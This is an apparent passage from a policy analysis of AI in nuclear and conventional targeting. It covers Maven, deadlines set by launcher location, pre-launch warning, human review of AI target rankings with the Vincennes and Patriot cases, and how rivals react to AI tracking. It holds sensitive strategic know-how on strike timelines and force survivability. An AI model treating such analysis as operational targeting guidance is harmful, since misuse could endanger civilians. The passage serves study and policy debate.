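### What the military did with the time Maven saved

Faster work could bring earlier deadlines if organisations use the time saved to do more instead of thinking for longer. No public evidence shows whether this happens in nuclear planning. The nearest evidence comes from the Maven Smart System, the American military's main AI program for conventional targeting.

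Maven's best-known result is a drop in targeting staff from about 2,000 in 2003 to 20 in 2022. This measures labour and does not establish that each decision took a hundredth of the time. The comparison also spans 19 years in which other technology improved. On speed, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the Middle East, who wrote in March 2026, during the war with Iran, that AI tools could reduce some processes from hours or even days to seconds.

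In the first 24 hours of that war, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says this was ten times what was possible before Maven. According to Breaking Defense, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, within the range of 300 to 500 that Al-Monitor (2026) reported after three weeks.

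So the military used much of its new capacity to strike more targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that such systems are mainly used to generate as many valuable targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. The war was still going on nearly nine months after it began.

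This evidence has limits. The Pentagon and Palantir, which makes Maven, declined to tell Al-Monitor how well the system had performed. Commanders may have wanted a very intense campaign from the start, in which case Maven supported the pace but did not cause it. There is also no public record of how long anyone deliberated over a target, before or after Maven, so the increase in strikes could have come with either more or less thought about each one.

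They do not show that faster processing left more time for checking. The Pentagon used outdated data for the strike on the school in Minab, which came on the first day, though no public evidence establishes that haste caused the mistake. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven had reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where the military had tried it out years earlier.

The evidence is clearer that speeding up one procedure creates pressure to speed up others. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that artillery units with faster targeting will run out of ammunition sooner, and propose using AI to speed up resupply. They also see a chance to shorten the 72 hours that the military allows for planning a day's air sorties. Both proposals make sense for conventional war, but they illustrate how a planning period that once looked fixed becomes open to change when staff no longer need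 all of it.

A rival might also respond by fielding weapons that arrive sooner. Chambers and colleagues reported in 2019 that potential adversaries were developing hypersonic and cruise missiles that could shorten American warning time. They did not attribute those weapons to AI, so their report does not show that AI would lead a rival to field them.

Much of the experience in Iran does not carry over to nuclear planning. An air campaign consists of thousands of strikes, so commanders can delegate most decisions and learn from one day's errors before the next. A president would authorise a nuclear strike personally, perhaps only once. A higher rate of strikes is not a sensible goal for that decision, and an incoming missile's flight time stays the same however efficient the staff becomes. The lesson about moving deadlines applies mainly to slower nuclear decisions, where people set many of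 the deadlines themselves.

Governments could adopt procedures that set a deadline for staff to deliver options and give the president all the time that automation saves. Exercises could measure how long the president had to deliberate, as well as how soon an order went out. Chambers and colleagues recommend that conference procedures never push a president towards a decision, and that advisers practise beforehand, since learning the vocabulary during a crisis wastes time that software cannot recover.

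### When a launcher's location expires

A mobile launcher can create a deadline even when no missile is in flight. If the launcher is about to move, a leader considering a counterforce strike has to choose before its known location goes out of date. Chambers and colleagues give the example of intelligence that North Korea is about to send its launchers out of their garrison, after which they would be harder to hit. In a war with Russia or China, the enemy might instead be destroying the American sensors that supply the locations. In both cases, leaders "may perceive a window" that is closing.

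The time budget then has a different starting term:

decision time = how long the location stays good − (assessment + conferencing + sending the order + flight time of one's own missile)

In Blair's timeline, at least 33 minutes pass between the president's choice and the first American warhead reaching Russia. He also allows nine minutes for assessment and conferencing, so if a launcher's location stays accurate for an hour, the president has 18 minutes to decide. If it stays accurate for only half an hour, the president has no time to decide, because the launcher would be gone before the warhead landed. Shorter-range weapons would change these numbers. But for long-range missiles, many brief sightings are useless and should create no pressure to decide quickly. The pressure comes from launchers that stay in place for hours, such as those still in their garrison.

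Better software could make this problem worse before making it better. In an invented example, sensors find each of 50 launchers four times a day, and each location stays good for an hour. The list would hold about eight usable locations at any moment, and one would expire roughly every seven minutes. If better image analysis tripled the sightings, the list would hold about 25, and one would expire every two and a half minutes. The deadlines would disappear only if the sensors could follow every launcher continuously, since a leader could then wait without losing any of the locations.

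The argument applies only if a leader is seriously considering a strike on nuclear forces, and if destroying the launchers whose current location is known would help enough to justify it. Against Russia or China that is doubtful. Chambers and colleagues write that the United States could not be confident of destroying either country's force, so the harms of a large strike would most likely outweigh its benefits. The argument is more plausible for a smaller arsenal such as North Korea's. No public record describes a leader who hurried a nuclear decision because a target's location would soon be out of date, so the argument rests on reasoning about incentives. The technology is plausible. CSIS's *Left of Launch* says that image-recognition models may help intelligence agencies detect the movement of mobile launchers and direct satellites towards them.

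Conventional weapons that could reach a launcher quickly would relieve some of the pressure on a president, who would not need a nuclear weapon to strike it in time. Chambers and colleagues favour developing such weapons, though they warn that adversaries might respond by building more nuclear weapons. Designers could also make the display less urgent. Instead of a countdown beside a target, which suggests that the chance to strike is about to be lost, it could show how likely the sensors are to find the launcher again. That estimate would often support waiting.

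### Updates that take up the decision

Frequent updates could use up a leader's attention even when every one of them is correct. Suppose a president has seven minutes to decide and, using invented figures, an update arrives every minute and takes 20 seconds to absorb. The interruptions would take a third of the time and leave about four minutes and 40 seconds for everything else. If software had made the assessment instant, the president would start with ten minutes, but the same interruptions would leave about six minutes and 40 seconds, which is less than the seven minutes available without either the software or the interruptions.

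Automated prioritisation would leave the president less time to decide only if the updates reached the president. Most changes to a target-priority list would stay with the staff. Only a change that altered a strike option, for example by adding a target near a city, would need to go further. Whether human reviewers on the staff can keep up with the changes is a separate problem.

There is little evidence on this point. Chambers and colleagues list information overload as one of several causes of miscalculation besides lack of time, but they did not study it in detail. They wanted the president's display to be detailed enough to reflect a complicated situation and simple enough to inform a choice, but they could not say how much detail would achieve both.

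Staff could fairly easily freeze the options when the president's briefing starts and interrupt only for news that changes what the president is choosing between, such as a finding that the alarm was false. The president might then approve a strike on a launcher that had moved since the briefing began. For a decision of this size, that seems less harmful than having the options change during the discussion.

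### Warning before anything has been launched

If software could detect preparations for an attack, a leader might have hours or days of warning before any missile launch. This looks like the largest possible gain in decision time, but it could also mean that the leader has to decide while a pre-emptive strike is still an option.

Acting at that stage is called "left of launch", because earlier events sit to the left on a timeline. Writers use the phrase in two ways. CSIS's *Left of Launch* applies it to any use of AI long before a launch decision, including maintenance and logistics. *The New Republic* applies it to stopping an opponent's missiles before they leave the ground, by cyberattack, sabotage or bombing. Only this narrower meaning involves pre-emption.

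The New Republic traces official interest in attacking missiles before launch to a 2014 memo by the heads of the American Army and Navy. Five years later, a government review made attacks on launchers part of missile defence. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists described such attacks as a first-strike capability. More recently, General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, told an interviewer that "left of launch counterattacks" would be central to it. Russia and China objected to this part of the project in a joint statement.

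These statements are good evidence that the United States wants to be able to strike before a launch, but weaker evidence for the article's further claim that AI will leave too little time for the phone calls and meetings that could calm a crisis. That depends on how leaders respond to an early warning, and they have not always responded by attacking. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the joint chiefs urged President Kennedy to bomb the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but he chose a blockade and secret diplomacy.

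Chambers and colleagues expect early warning to give leaders more time. They recommend that the United States get better at noticing signs such as unusual movements of nuclear forces or intercepted orders, a skill they think has declined since the Cold War. Staff could then start preparing options and gathering advisers before a crisis peaked. The researchers rate improving this skill above improving the sensors that detect missiles in flight. They argue that a false positive would do limited harm because the warning would trigger only planning and discussion.

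But they also defend the option of destroying an opponent's nuclear forces before it uses them, and they count failing to strike in time as a form of miscalculation. The same warning could therefore prompt either a meeting or an attack. If it prompts a meeting, the leader gains hours, but a leader who is thinking of striking first has to act before the opponent launches, and nobody knows when that will be. A program might estimate that the launch is a day away, but a leader who feared it was an hour away would feel the pressure of the shorter deadline. Most alarms about rare events are false, so the opponent may not be about to launch at all.

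Leaders would therefore feel pressure to strike first only if they believed the prediction, thought a first strike would prevent most of the damage, and saw no safer way to reduce it. A government could reduce this pressure by deciding in advance that predictive warnings may trigger only reversible steps, such as calling advisers together, moving the president or sending more submarines to sea. Those steps protect its forces, giving it less reason to strike first, although an opponent might read some of them as preparations for an attack.

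### How a secure second strike removes the deadline

The seven-minute limit in Blair's timeline applies only if the president wants to launch the silo missiles before they are destroyed. A president willing to lose them could decide after minute 17. In the same timeline, American submarines start firing between minutes 35 and 40, after the first Russian warheads have exploded, and bombers attack 8 to 12 hours after the Russian launch. Submarines on patrol could also wait longer.

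If the United States had a policy of not launching on warning, and the forces to make it credible, decision time could grow from minutes to hours or more. Faster assessment adds four minutes at most. With such a policy, a president could also wait to see whether anything exploded, which is the surest way to identify a false alarm. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) notes that no one can recall a launch order if the alarm turns out to be false.

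*Trump and the Nuclear Codes* argues that deterrence no longer needs a quick launch from silos, because most American nuclear weapons are on submarines that such an attack could not reach. But waiting also requires that someone with the authority to order a strike survives, along with a way of sending the order. The Arms Control Association article describes American command and communications as acutely vulnerable. A president who expected to lose contact with the forces would still feel pressed to act, however many submarines were at sea. Chambers and colleagues therefore want more resilient communications as well as weapons that can survive.

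Military support for a quick launch goes back decades. A 1968 history of Strategic Air Command, released by the National Security Archive, called firing on warning "the best military answer" to Soviet submarines that threatened the silos. Today's defenders usually argue for keeping the option to launch on warning, not for planning to use it. According to Chambers and colleagues, several administrations have had a policy of not relying on it.

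Their main reason is that the option makes a disarming attack harder to plan. Russia could not be confident of destroying American land-based missiles if they might leave before its warheads arrived. If the United States gave up the option, Russia might be more optimistic about what a first strike could achieve. A secret promise not to launch on warning would not avoid this, because adversaries might find out. Chambers and colleagues also object to physical changes that would make missiles slower to launch. In a crisis, both sides might race to make their missiles ready again, which would tempt one to attack first, and crews without a daily mission would lose their skill. A bipartisan commission in 2009 and the Obama administration's 2010 nuclear review also rejected such changes, though the commission wanted both the American and Russian presidents to have more time to decide.

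The objections to physical changes are the strongest part of this case, but they do not apply to a policy that leaves the missiles ready and simply plans for the president to wait. Against that policy, the defenders have to rely on the extra deterrence that a possible quick launch provides, which by their own account cannot be very large at present. The same study says that Russia would almost certainly fail to destroy most American nuclear forces unless it became dramatically better at finding submarines, and it calls a full disarming attack the least likely of the cases it considers. It still argues that even a small contribution to deterrence is worth having, because the country's existence would be at stake. The study draws mainly on interviews with current and former officials, and acknowledges that many of its conclusions are subjective.

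The disagreement is therefore about how to weigh two small probabilities: that giving up the option would encourage an attack, and that keeping it would lead to a launch on a false warning. AI could change either probability. Software that filtered out false alarms would make the option safer to keep, while software that found submarines would weaken the argument for waiting. Waiting is much riskier for a country whose forces might not survive a first strike. Such a country would find it harder to hold back during a false alarm, and would benefit more than the United States from a few extra minutes to decide.

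## Can human reviewers catch a wrong ranking?

Human reviewers can catch a wrong ranking if they see the evidence behind it, have time to check it, and can stop the change before anyone relies on it. Military training may help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found that West Point cadets followed wrong advice from an AI about 8% of the time, compared with about 18% for members of the public of similar age and education. But the cadets judged one aircraft at a time, while officers reviewing a target list would also have to keep up with continual changes to it.

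Reviewers can rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, which is called automation bias, or reject it even when it is more reliable than their own judgement, which is called algorithm aversion. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a British example of automation bias, in which a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local post offices. Managers found it easier to believe that hundreds of people were stealing than that the software was faulty.

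Automation bias can cause errors of commission, where someone acts on bad output, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the machine raised no alert. A reviewer of a target list could make either error, by approving a base that has wrongly risen to third place or by never looking at one that has wrongly fallen to sixtieth.

### Three points of review

Suppose a satellite photographs six trucks leaving a missile base, and software raises its threat assessment for the base. An intelligence analyst reviewing the change can open the photograph, compare it with earlier ones and check whether the trucks leave every Tuesday. The analyst estimates a 60% chance that the base is preparing an attack and accepts the new assessment as "probable".

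A planner then reviews the changed list, on which the base has risen from 14th to third. The planner can check whether the new order fits the political guidance and whether suitable weapons are available, but is less likely to look at the photograph. The planner accepts the list and adds the base to a limited strike option. A briefing has room for only a few options, so the planner drops an older version that did not include the base.

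The president can choose one of the remaining options, reject them all or ask for something else, but cannot choose the version that the planner dropped. The trucks don't appear in the briefing, so the president has no obvious reason to ask about them. With several hours available, the president could ask what the staff had left out, and the planner could rebuild the missing option. Blair's timeline allows seven minutes, which would hardly be enough time to do this.

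The person who gives final approval also cannot recover uncertainty that someone removed earlier. In the example, 60% became "probable", then third place, then a line in a strike option. If the option makes sense only when three such judgements are all correct, and they are independent, the chance of that is about 22%. The president would see the three targets but not that probability.

### How a false report reached the captain of the USS Vincennes

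On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing nearly 300 people. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and decided to fire about seven minutes after first detecting the airliner on radar.

Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew did not recognise this, which would mean the crew overrode a correct identification. The official inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), supports a narrower claim. Aegis was not designed to identify aircraft types, but it measured the airliner's altitude correctly, and members of the crew reported that the plane was descending when Aegis showed it climbing.

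The mistakes started with the operators. One announced that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter after his equipment picked up a military identification signal. The equipment kept checking the same area until someone moved its range setting by hand, so the signal may have come from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian planes shared. Another operator reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the ship's recordings show that it climbed steadily the whole time.

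The captain's air-warfare adviser passed on the report that the aircraft was descending without checking the display in front of him, which would have shown the correct altitude. He later said of the operators, "I had no reason to doubt them." The captain was concentrating on the gunboats, and the large screen he used could not show altitude in real time. One officer stood up and said that the aircraft might be commercial. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge this, but the aircraft remained labeled an F-14.

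Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who led Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably hadn't determined the outcome, since the captain still faced an unidentified aircraft flying towards him and ignoring warnings. Correcting this error might therefore not have saved the airliner.

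Algorithm aversion does not explain the case well, because nobody saw the correct altitude and decided to distrust it. Medical specialists who advised the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which someone who expects an attack misreads the evidence to fit that expectation. A planner who already accepts that a base is dangerous could misread the next photograph in the same way.

### Forty changes an hour

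Careful reviewers can still fail if there are too few of them. In a hypothetical example, a system proposes 40 changes to a target list every hour, and three reviewers, who each need ten minutes per change, can examine 18 of them. The other 22 take effect without review if the default rule is "accept unless rejected", or wait if it is "hold until approved".

To compare the rules, suppose that 10% of the proposed changes are wrong and that the 18 are a fair sample. Assume also that the reviewers catch 80% of the wrong changes they examine and never reject a correct one. The table gives the average result after one hour.

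| | Accept unless rejected | Hold until approved |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in force that nobody examined | 22 | 0 |
| Wrong changes in force | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Correct changes still waiting | 0 | 19.8 |

Under "accept unless rejected", even perfect reviewers would leave 2.2 wrong changes in force every hour, because they would never see them. Better training could remove only the other 0.4. Most of the errors here get through because of staffing and the default rule, however sceptical the reviewers are. By contrast, Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main risks of military AI come more from how people use it and over-rely on it than from the technology. That may be true in many other cases.

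"Hold until approved" keeps the old ranking in force, and that ranking may also be wrong, so this option may be less safe than it looks in the table. The queue grows by 22 changes an hour and contains 132 after six hours. If the reviewers work in order, a change that joins the queue then will wait more than seven hours, and a mobile launcher may have moved again by the time they reach it.

Commanders would probably want every change reviewed. Seven reviewers could keep up, or the three could spend four and a half minutes on each change instead of ten. At ten minutes each, the three catch about 1.4 of the four wrong changes that arrive every hour, or 36%. They would catch more by rushing if they could still spot more than 36% of the errors in four and a half minutes. But rushing would also leave a record of a completed review for all 40 changes, and planners might trust the list more than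 they should.

The example so far leaves out algorithm aversion. If reviewers also rejected 10% of the correct changes they examined, they would reject about 1.6 correct changes an hour, slightly more than the number of wrong ones they caught. The review would then improve the list only if accepting those wrong changes would have done more harm than rejecting the correct ones.

Saltini and colleagues describe a design close to "accept unless rejected", since the new order becomes the working list immediately. Holding only the changes near the top of the list for review would use the reviewers' time better. If 12 of the 40 changes were near the top, the reviewers would have time for six others, which the software should pick at random. The random sample would miss most errors in the rest of the list, but it would show whether the error rate was rising. If the software instead sent reviewers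 only the changes it rated least certain, they would never see the mistakes it made with high confidence.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. In its automatic mode, Patriot fires at anything it classifies as a threat unless an operator stops it. The F-18 was shot down after commanders had tried to add a human check.

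The most detailed account is *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s. After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before each shot, so units put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but because the software was still in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. The missile's sensor searched for a ballistic missile and detected the F-18 instead.

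The officer thought he was taking a preparatory step, but the software treated it as permission to fire. Planning software could have a similar flaw if opening a held change to the target list for inspection also released it, or if the software marked a change as approved once an officer had viewed it.

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot's engagements in that phase of the war. Hawley gives the count as two out of 11. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board (2005), found that operators had learned to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days in which Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a very low misidentification rate was likely to result in a friendly aircraft being targeted eventually.

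The same panel judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since none of the nine missiles caused damage. Automatic firing makes sense against a heavy missile attack, when people would be too slow. The panel thought it was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft and recommended giving operators more control. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that an Army briefing had also urged crews to run the system manually.

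Manual approval would not have fully solved the problem. According to Kahn and colleagues, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the incidents, and a person confirmed the wrong identification. They contrast the Army with the Navy, which taught crews of its similar Aegis system to make the decisions themselves and to expect equipment faults. But the Vincennes was an Aegis ship, so the Navy's approach did not prevent a disaster either.

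### The dispute over Lavender

Israel used a program called Lavender to help recommend targets in Gaza. Early reports said officers had only seconds to decide on each strike. In a footnote to their cadet study, Kahn and colleagues call those reports probably incorrect, citing a 2024 Washington Post article. They write that the program's use instead reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had agreed to accept. Without records of how long each review took, outsiders cannot settle the dispute.

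The two accounts imply different remedies. If officers had only seconds to review each recommendation, more reviewers or fewer recommendations would help. If commanders had set the acceptable confidence too low, extra time would change little. Suppose, for illustration, that the rule allows a strike whenever the software is at least 90% confident, and that its confidence scores are accurate. One in ten recommendations with a score of exactly 90% will be wrong. An officer who checks only that the score meets the rule will approve them all, however long the check takes.

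For a nuclear target list, the equivalent rule would be the threat score at which a target enters a strike option. Reviewers could apply that rule correctly every time and still approve wrong targets, so someone would also have to review the rule.

### How often people follow wrong advice

The cadet study measured automation bias directly. Participants had to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with only seven or ten seconds each and without a clear view of every feature. In most of these rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or still in testing.

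In May 2025, 236 of the 529 invited cadets completed the survey. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries who took the same test in 2022. All had attended university and were 25 or younger.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| 95% confidence interval for following wrong advice | 4.4–12.1% | 15.0–21.3% |

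The rates for wrong advice cover the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer for themselves. They are adjusted for differences in practice scores, age, sex, knowledge of AI and trust in it. The paper's unadjusted rates, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower, apparently because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were better calibrated, meaning that they trusted the adviser closer to as much as it deserved. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the public. But the advisers described as well tested were wrong as often as the others, so the cadets gained nothing in the experiment by trusting them more, though paying attention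 to testing is sensible in real life. A nuclear threat assessment could also come with an impressive description, even though nobody could have tested it on a real attack.

The study is less informative about algorithm aversion. It reports rates of about 45% for both groups, but these probably include rounds in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer, leaving nothing to change. Otherwise, since about half the advice was right, the rates would mean that participants had refused about nine out of ten correct suggestions. The rates therefore cannot show how often people rejected advice that would have helped.

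It is also unclear why the cadets did better. West Point teaches its students about AI, but it also selects them, and the public took the test three years earlier, before AI tools became so common. In the statistical analysis, knowledge of AI did not by itself predict who would follow wrong advice. The authors acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference.

The cadets were students answering a survey for a little course credit, outside any crisis, and their answers had no consequences. Other features of the test may have made automation bias look rarer than it would be in practice. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer who opens a changed list sees the software's answer first. The test also measured only errors of commission, so it did not cover targets that nobody checks because the software has moved them down.

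The comparison group came from a larger survey of 9,000 adults. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used that survey to study how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. People with the least knowledge of, familiarity with and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with a moderate background in AI, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident. But these figures count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a higher rate does not always mean more automation bias.

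Better evidence comes from the people who did poorly during practice. As their background in AI increased, the share who used the advice correctly rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. People who did well during practice were less likely to change their answers. These results suggest that reviewers of target lists need to know about AI and also be good at reading satellite images and intelligence reports.

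Horowitz (2026) expects that automation bias may become less likely as people gain experience with AI. Patriot's history is a reason to doubt this. Hawley writes that its apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War made the Army complacent, and that the Army then reduced training and put less experienced crews in charge. People who use many AI tools may learn that AI makes mistakes, but they may still stop checking a system that has been nearly always right for years. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 research review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Reviewers might therefore be least alert to an error in a target list that had been right for months.

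### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The best-supported general advice is to make reviewers check something for themselves. Kahn and colleagues cite Romeo and Conti's 2025 review of research on automation bias, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A language model's explanation of why a base had moved up the list could therefore make a wrong ranking more convincing.

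Real cases offer some support for showing reviewers raw measurements instead of verdicts, but they conflict. In June 1980, officers dismissed a false warning partly because they could see that the sensors had detected nothing, while Petrov's screen in 1983 gave him a verdict and a confidence rating. On the Vincennes, several consoles showed the correct altitude as a number, but the adviser did not look at it. Crowe suggested adding the word "ascending" or "descending" to the large screen, which would have given the captain more interpretation. A target list could show both the measurements and the verdict, with a note such as "six trucks, one photograph, three hours old" beside the new rank.

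The case for displaying uncertainty is weaker. In slides for a risk assessment conference, Stein proposes telling people about uncertainty and limits before they see the AI's conclusion. The cadets' response to the descriptions of testing suggests that some reviewers would use such information. But the experiment did not test displaying a range or a probability, and the public largely ignored the descriptions. A displayed probability of attack would also depend partly on a guess at the base rate of attacks.

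Stein also recommends that people form their own view before they see the AI's. The experiments cannot show whether this helps, because every participant did it. An analyst could record a judgement of the photograph before seeing the new threat score, but few planners would have time to rank a thousand targets by hand before looking at the software's list.

An independent second team can help if its disagreement stops the change. In 1988, the frigate USS Sides was tracking the same airliner as the Vincennes, using its own sensors. The Sides's captain judged it no threat, partly because of its course and because it was not emitting a fighter's radar signals. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as an airliner and telling an officer, who did not remember hearing it. U.S. Department of Defense investigators recorded that the captain then turned his attention to another aircraft. The Vincennes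 fired at the airliner even though the Sides had assessed it more accurately.

A second team also leaves fewer reviewers for other changes. In the workload example, two reviewers who each independently catch 80% of errors would together catch 96%. But if two reviewers had to examine every change, the team of three could cover only nine changes an hour instead of 18, and would catch about 0.9 wrong changes an hour instead of 1.4. Unless commanders add staff, a second review makes sense only for the few changes that could alter a strike option.

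Practical evidence on training with planted errors is mixed. After 2003, the Army added incidents like the two shootings to Patriot training and taught operators to question the system's identifications. Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in later tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Crews may learn to recognise the errors that instructors plant without getting better at spotting new ones. Hawley thinks crews also need longer training with difficult cases and enough time in the job to become experts.

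Commanders can also use planted errors to measure how many mistakes their reviewers catch. If reviewers found 40 out of 50, their true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 67% and 89%. Without such a test, a commander who sees few rejected changes cannot tell whether the software is accurate or the reviewers have stopped looking. The errors would have to go into a separate copy of the list so that no one mistakes them for real entries. In November 1979, a simulated attack got into the live warning display and fighters took off in response.

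## How would a rival react to a target list that updates itself?

A rival could not see a secret target list change, but it could see the satellites, drones, ships and bombers that moved as a result. It would have to guess how well the software behind those movements worked. Its reaction would depend largely on how confident it was in its second-strike capability. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects governments that are confident they could retaliate to be careful with AI in their nuclear forces, and less confident governments to take more risks. This prediction is based on theory, and there is almost no evidence to test it because militaries have barely begun to put AI into nuclear systems.

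### Why better tracking could alarm a rival

Countries put some of their nuclear weapons on submarines and truck-mounted launchers so that an enemy cannot find and destroy them all. Shanahan considers it "especially destabilizing" for a state to use AI to monitor such forces continuously, because a country that expected to lose them would have more reason to use them first. The problem would be worse if the country doing the tracking had also automated part of its decision or launch process. Shanahan adds that it could be destabilising if others merely believe a state is putting AI into its nuclear command, so a rival might react to a system that worked badly or did not exist.

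SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, made a similar argument in June 2025 but focused on conventional weapons. AI could make these better at finding and hitting launchers, submarines and command posts. A country might then fear losing its nuclear forces in a purely conventional war. SIPRI also expects the side with the better technology to be more tempted to try such an attack.

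A frightened rival's most dangerous reaction would be to strike first. It could instead send its launchers out of their garrisons and its submarines to sea, where they would be harder to destroy, but the other side might take the movement for preparation to attack. The rival could also raise its alert level, which would speed up a launch and leave less time to notice a mistake. SIPRI notes that China and India typically store their warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, and a government that feared a disarming strike might stop doing so. It might also adopt launch on warning, or authorise commanders in advance to launch without a fresh order from the capital. Horowitz thinks fast conventional wars could create incentives for both policies, because leaders may fear losing before they have had time to decide.

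Over several years, a rival could build more weapons. SIPRI thinks worry about advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) projects that the Chinese arsenal will grow from about 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035. A rival could also put weapons on uncrewed craft that stay at sea for long periods, as Russia has said it will do with its Poseidon underwater drone. Horowitz writes that this could make retaliation more certain for a country with few weapons, but nobody would be aboard to make a judgement in a crisis.

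Russia and China's joint statement against the pre-launch attacks planned for Golden Dome is good evidence that both governments want to be seen opposing the attacks. It is weaker evidence of what they fear, since governments often object to a rival's weapons whether or not they expect them to work. Russia and China would probably object even if people did all the targeting, because the plan would still threaten their missiles.

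Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) described a report that the research organisation RAND wrote after workshops with nuclear and AI specialists. The report concluded that even a modest improvement in combining data to track enemy missiles "might substantially undermine a state's sense of security".

The table uses invented numbers to show how a country could reasonably feel less safe even though its enemy still could not disarm it. It assumes that the attacker has the same chance of destroying each launcher and that the results are independent.

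| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 10 | Chance that none of the 10 survives | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none of the 100 survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% | 50 | almost zero |
| 90% | 1 | 35% | 10 | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% | 1 | 37% |

If better tracking raised the chance of destroying each launcher from 50% to 90%, a country with 100 launchers would expect to keep 10 instead of 50, losing four-fifths of the force it was counting on for retaliation. The attacker would still have almost no chance of destroying all 100. A country with only ten launchers would be much worse off. This fits SIPRI's judgement that large and varied arsenals will probably remain secure in the near term, while smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable.

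### Why launchers and submarines are still hard to track

Horowitz explains that to disarm a country, an attacker has to track all the launchers across a large territory at the same time, send their locations to the strike forces, and hit them before they move. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues examined a claim that satellites passing every 24 minutes, together with long-range drones and other sensors, could track mobile launchers in real time. They doubted that anyone could collect and process data on a whole missile force accurately and quickly enough to guide a strike.

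Suppose, for illustration, that a launcher travels at 40 kilometres an hour. It could be 16 kilometres away by the next satellite pass. If a missile then takes 30 minutes to arrive, the launcher could be 36 kilometres from where the satellite last detected it, somewhere in an area of about 4,000 square kilometres. It would probably stay on roads, and software that had learned its usual routes could narrow the search, but the crew could choose a different route or park in a tunnel.

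AI can help with hiding as well as finding. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* describes another RAND report, which proposes "fog of war machines", AI systems that would coordinate swarms of decoys to conceal real forces. If a country had 50 launchers and 150 decoys that software could not tell apart from them, an attacker able to strike 100 objects would destroy 25 launchers on average. A decoy that fooled the software once would probably fool it everywhere, which means many launchers could survive the same attack.

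A rival could also attack the sensors. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) reports on a study by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. The experts consulted listed blinding surveillance sensors among the most likely attacks on military AI. They also expected adversaries to feed the software confusing information, cut undersea cables and spy on suppliers' laboratories. Blinding a satellite might protect launchers from a strike, but it could also escalate the conflict.

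Submarines are harder to follow than trucks, and Horowitz doubts that AI will make them easy to find. The argument that it will relies on placing sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and using software to pick out a submarine's traces from the noise. Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research effort, set out to build large ocean datasets and train software to track better than people can. But underwater drones have little room for batteries, have to stay quiet, and cannot easily send data through water. Tracking even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known narrow passages, would require a huge number of sensors. These limits come from batteries, electronics and physics, so better AI alone would not remove them.

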